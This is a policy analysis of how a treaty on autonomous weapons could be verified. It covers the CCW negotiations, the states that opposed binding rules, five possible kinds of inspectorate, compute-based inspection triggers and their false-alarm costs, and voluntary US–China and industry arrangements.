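A definition based on capability prevents a state from relabelling a weapon by changing its orders. It also makes inspection harder, because an inspector would have to establish what the software could do in every mode. Gubrud and Altmann designed their attack records to avoid that task.

### No outside checks

Under the December draft, states would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, and outsiders would have no right to inspect anything. The draft encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, taking national security and trade secrets into account.

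In den Bosch's summary of the adopted text mentions no inspections either. In the transcript, France's delegate lists "verification measures" among the text's contents, but neither the December draft nor In den Bosch's summary contains anything that would let one state check another, so the phrase may be an interpreter's or the transcription software's mistake. Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, at least one of which inspectors would need to learn what a weapon can attack.

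The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding two limits on targets. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The second limit would exclude objects that are military only because of how they are used, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

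Both additions would make instructions easier to inspect. If a weapon's permitted target categories included "person", an inspector could report a breach without knowing anything about the mission. But the restriction on objects would give an enemy who knew about it good reason to hide launchers in civilian vehicles. An autonomous drone could attack a purpose-built missile carrier but not a cement lorry with a launcher under its tarpaulin, even when a pilot could lawfully bomb that lorry.

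### Who opposed what

Accounts of the November conference differ on which states prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, partly because states resisted in different ways. Stanciuc reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The talks continued informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

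Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, while the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as relayed by Yeni Şafak, names only the United States and Russia. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. These accounts are compatible if Russia did most of the procedural blocking and a larger group opposed a binding outcome. But the longer list of opponents relies on two unnamed diplomats from a bloc that Russia had shut out.

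Russia and the United States had given different reasons in September. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The American delegate asked for several years of work, with more sessions and with subgroups for legal and technical questions, but did not reject an instrument.

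China is on none of these lists of opponents. In September its delegate supported developing rules under the Convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, a position compatible with almost any result. In a body that decides by consensus, a government can stay quiet when it expects others to object, so China's silence is weak evidence of whether it would accept a treaty.

Seven states had formally proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that at least four of them, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. France suggested a document with some binding parts and some voluntary ones. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reported that Ukraine also supported a protocol or was willing to accept one. Its position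 is notable because jamming gives it a stronger reason than most countries to want autonomous drones.

The number of states that support negotiations depends on what they are asked to support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were members of the Convention, or 52 per cent of its membership. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But a vote there commits a government to very little, and some of those states may have wanted a non-binding instrument.

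### Five candidates for the job

If governments agreed on a rule, they would still have to choose a monitor. One option is an organisation devoted to autonomous weapons, like the one in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, which would archive hashes of attack records. Another is a larger inspectorate for AI, modelled on the nuclear or chemical agencies. Two rivals could also inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did. Government institutes that test AI models could extend their work to military systems. States could instead limit themselves to voluntary confidence-building measures, which make their conduct easier for others to predict.

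| Candidate | Mandate | Access | Staff and funding | Who decides | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous-weapons organisation | Check that a person ordered each attack | Hashes, then selected records | Small staff; members' dues | Random selection, or members with evidence | Report to members |
| AI inspectorate | Check declared computing and models | Remote data and site visits | Many specialists; members' dues | Set triggers, routine schedules or members' requests | Report to members or the UN |
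| Two-country arrangement | Whatever the two agree | Each side's officials visit the other | Each side pays its own | Both, or either within agreed quotas | Retaliate or withdraw |
| Network of national institutes | Test models and share methods | What developers and ministries permit | Government scientists; national budgets | Each institute for itself | Publish or warn |
| Voluntary measures | Exchange information | What each state offers | A few officials | Each state for itself | Complain |

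Most of these entries are hypothetical, since only the last two kinds of activity exist in some form for AI. National institutes already have the technical skill. AISI, for instance, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's classifiers switched off, but it depended on the company's cooperation. An institute would need permission from another country's armed forces to test their targeting software.

A monitor cannot decide by consensus, as the Convention does, because a suspected state could veto its own inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. States that accepted such a rule for AI would give up the veto that several of them used or relied on in November.

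Deciding to inspect is also easier than deciding how to respond to a violation. An international agency can report that a state refused entry, but other governments must then decide whether to impose sanctions, suspend the treaty or do nothing. A two-country arrangement has a simpler remedy, because the injured side can stop complying. That could deter cheating between equally powerful states, but it would not help a small state that fears a large neighbour's drones.

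### Inspections without an accuser

The most specific proposal for an AI inspectorate came out of the April 2026 research sprint at Uppsala University that also produced Miars and colleagues' index. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Treaties between two countries used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time.

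The paper concludes that a treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The data only partly support this, since slightly more than half of multilateral treaties used other arrangements. The data also cover only what negotiators chose, not how well it worked.

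The proposed organisation would rely mainly on a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with information that computing sites volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others at a member's request or after an anomaly. Sufficiently unusual computing at a site would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

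Governments have been unwilling to demand challenge inspections, especially of a state with a powerful protector. The automatic trigger is meant to solve this problem. Inspectors would go under a rule written years earlier, so a small country would not have to accuse China or the United States, and the inspected state could treat the visit as routine instead of as an insult.

The inspection workload would depend heavily on how often the trigger went off by mistake, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave its calibration to later work. Suppose that the network compared expected and observed activity at 1,000 sites every week. If 1 per cent of these comparisons raised a false alarm, the result would be about 520 needless inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention's agency has about 100 inspectors. The same number, in teams of five that each made 30 one-week visits a year, could carry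 out 600 inspections, so false alarms would take up most of their time.

A stricter trigger with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would reduce the needless visits to 52. It would also miss more violations in any given week, although a long one would give it many chances. If it had a one-in-five chance each week of catching a secret training run, the chance over eight weeks would be

1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 0.83

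That assumes the weeks are independent. An operator who found a convincing way to disguise the work one week would probably succeed the next week too, so the true figure would be lower.

Pay could also make inspectors hard to recruit. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying a hundred inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. Governments could easily afford that, but an international agency might struggle to justify paying inspectors several times as much as its managers. The inspectors would also have to revise their methods often, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Members who needed a decade to agree on a definition would be slow to approve each revision.

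For military AI, the larger difficulty is that compute anomalies can reveal unusual computing but not forbidden instructions. A strike team using a declared model to find lorries would cause no anomaly, and a small vision model for a drone takes too little computing to train to stand out. The network would also have the least data on classified sites, which may generate their own electricity and whose operators would be unlikely to volunteer information.

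Designers could base triggers on other evidence, such as a weapon's software hash changing without a declared update, or a control station no longer sending hashes of attack records while its unit is plainly still fighting. These signals are more closely related to the orders that a treaty would restrict, but they would produce false alarms in wartime, when engineers update software in a hurry and jamming cuts links. A government could also refuse an automatic inspection, and other states would then have to decide what to do about it, as they would if it refused an ordinary one.

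### The Washington–Beijing channel and the White House accord

Two arrangements from September 2026 involve the governments and companies with the most advanced AI, but neither provides for inspections. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue simply an AI dialogue in its statement.

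A channel of this kind lets one government ask the other about a particular event and compare the answer with its own intelligence. It could be useful if, for example, a faulty update sent a drone across a border and the other side had minutes to decide whether it was an attack. It would not let either government see the drone's target list or the order its operator gave, and third countries would learn only what the two governments chose to tell them.

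In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor could be independent of the company and see records that no foreign inspector would, but only records the company holds. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, so its auditor could not have read them either. An auditor at OpenAI might see more, because OpenAI runs its own classifiers, but only if the Pentagon allowed someone without a military role to look at classified requests.

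### Whether great powers would admit inspectors

Sceptics argue that great powers will never let inspectors into their weapons projects, so designing an inspectorate is a waste of effort. The states with the most capable weapons have the most to lose from exposing them, and they can block any rule made by consensus. If the others adopt a treaty without them, it will not cover the weapons that matter most. Singapore's delegate warned in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out.

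Recent events support the sceptics. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in November, Turkey had already ruled out sharing code, and the last treaty that let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's nuclear forces has expired. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security also suggests that states would refuse monitoring, since an attacker could learn a great deal from a drone's targeting software.

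Soviet and American monitors spent years checking what left each other's missile plants without going inside. This precedent suggests that great powers may accept inspectors who can check one thing and see little else. Engineers have not yet produced a way to check the instructions in a weapon while revealing so little.

Advocates of a gradual approach reply that states can begin partial monitoring before any treaty exists. For example, governments could deposit hashes of their attack records with a trusted intermediary, as Altmann suggests. States could also declare how many AI chips their military sites hold, or explain how they review new weapons. In September, the American delegate proposed voluntary exchanges about such practices, calling them a "confidence building and transparency measure". India's delegate wanted the expert group to discuss how states apply the agreed elements at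 home. Countries that resist a treaty have proposed some of these steps, which could therefore start during the two-year mandate.

The steps differ greatly in what they would let anyone check. A government can describe an excellent review procedure and then ignore it, and its listeners would have no way to find out. A deposited hash commits a state to its original records, though the state could still refuse to open them. Factory and export records allow some checking of a declared number of chips. Exchanges of practice are the easiest to agree on because they reveal the least, and governments might use them to postpone anything stronger. Campaigners already complain that the talks themselves are used this way.

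States that want a treaty could also go ahead without the others, as governments did when they negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the Convention. South Africa, South Korea, India and Russia all warned in September against moving or duplicating the talks. A smaller treaty could still create an inspectorate and give it practice. But its first members would probably be the states least likely to break the rule, and finding that Austria and New Zealand comply would not reassure other states about Russia.

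Negotiators would learn far more if Ukraine took part. If it deposited hashes of the records from even a sample of its drone attacks, negotiators could find out before 2028 whether the records survive jamming, how often honest crews leave gaps and how much work the checking takes. But Ukraine would be taking a real risk, because Russia could learn from the time stamps alone.
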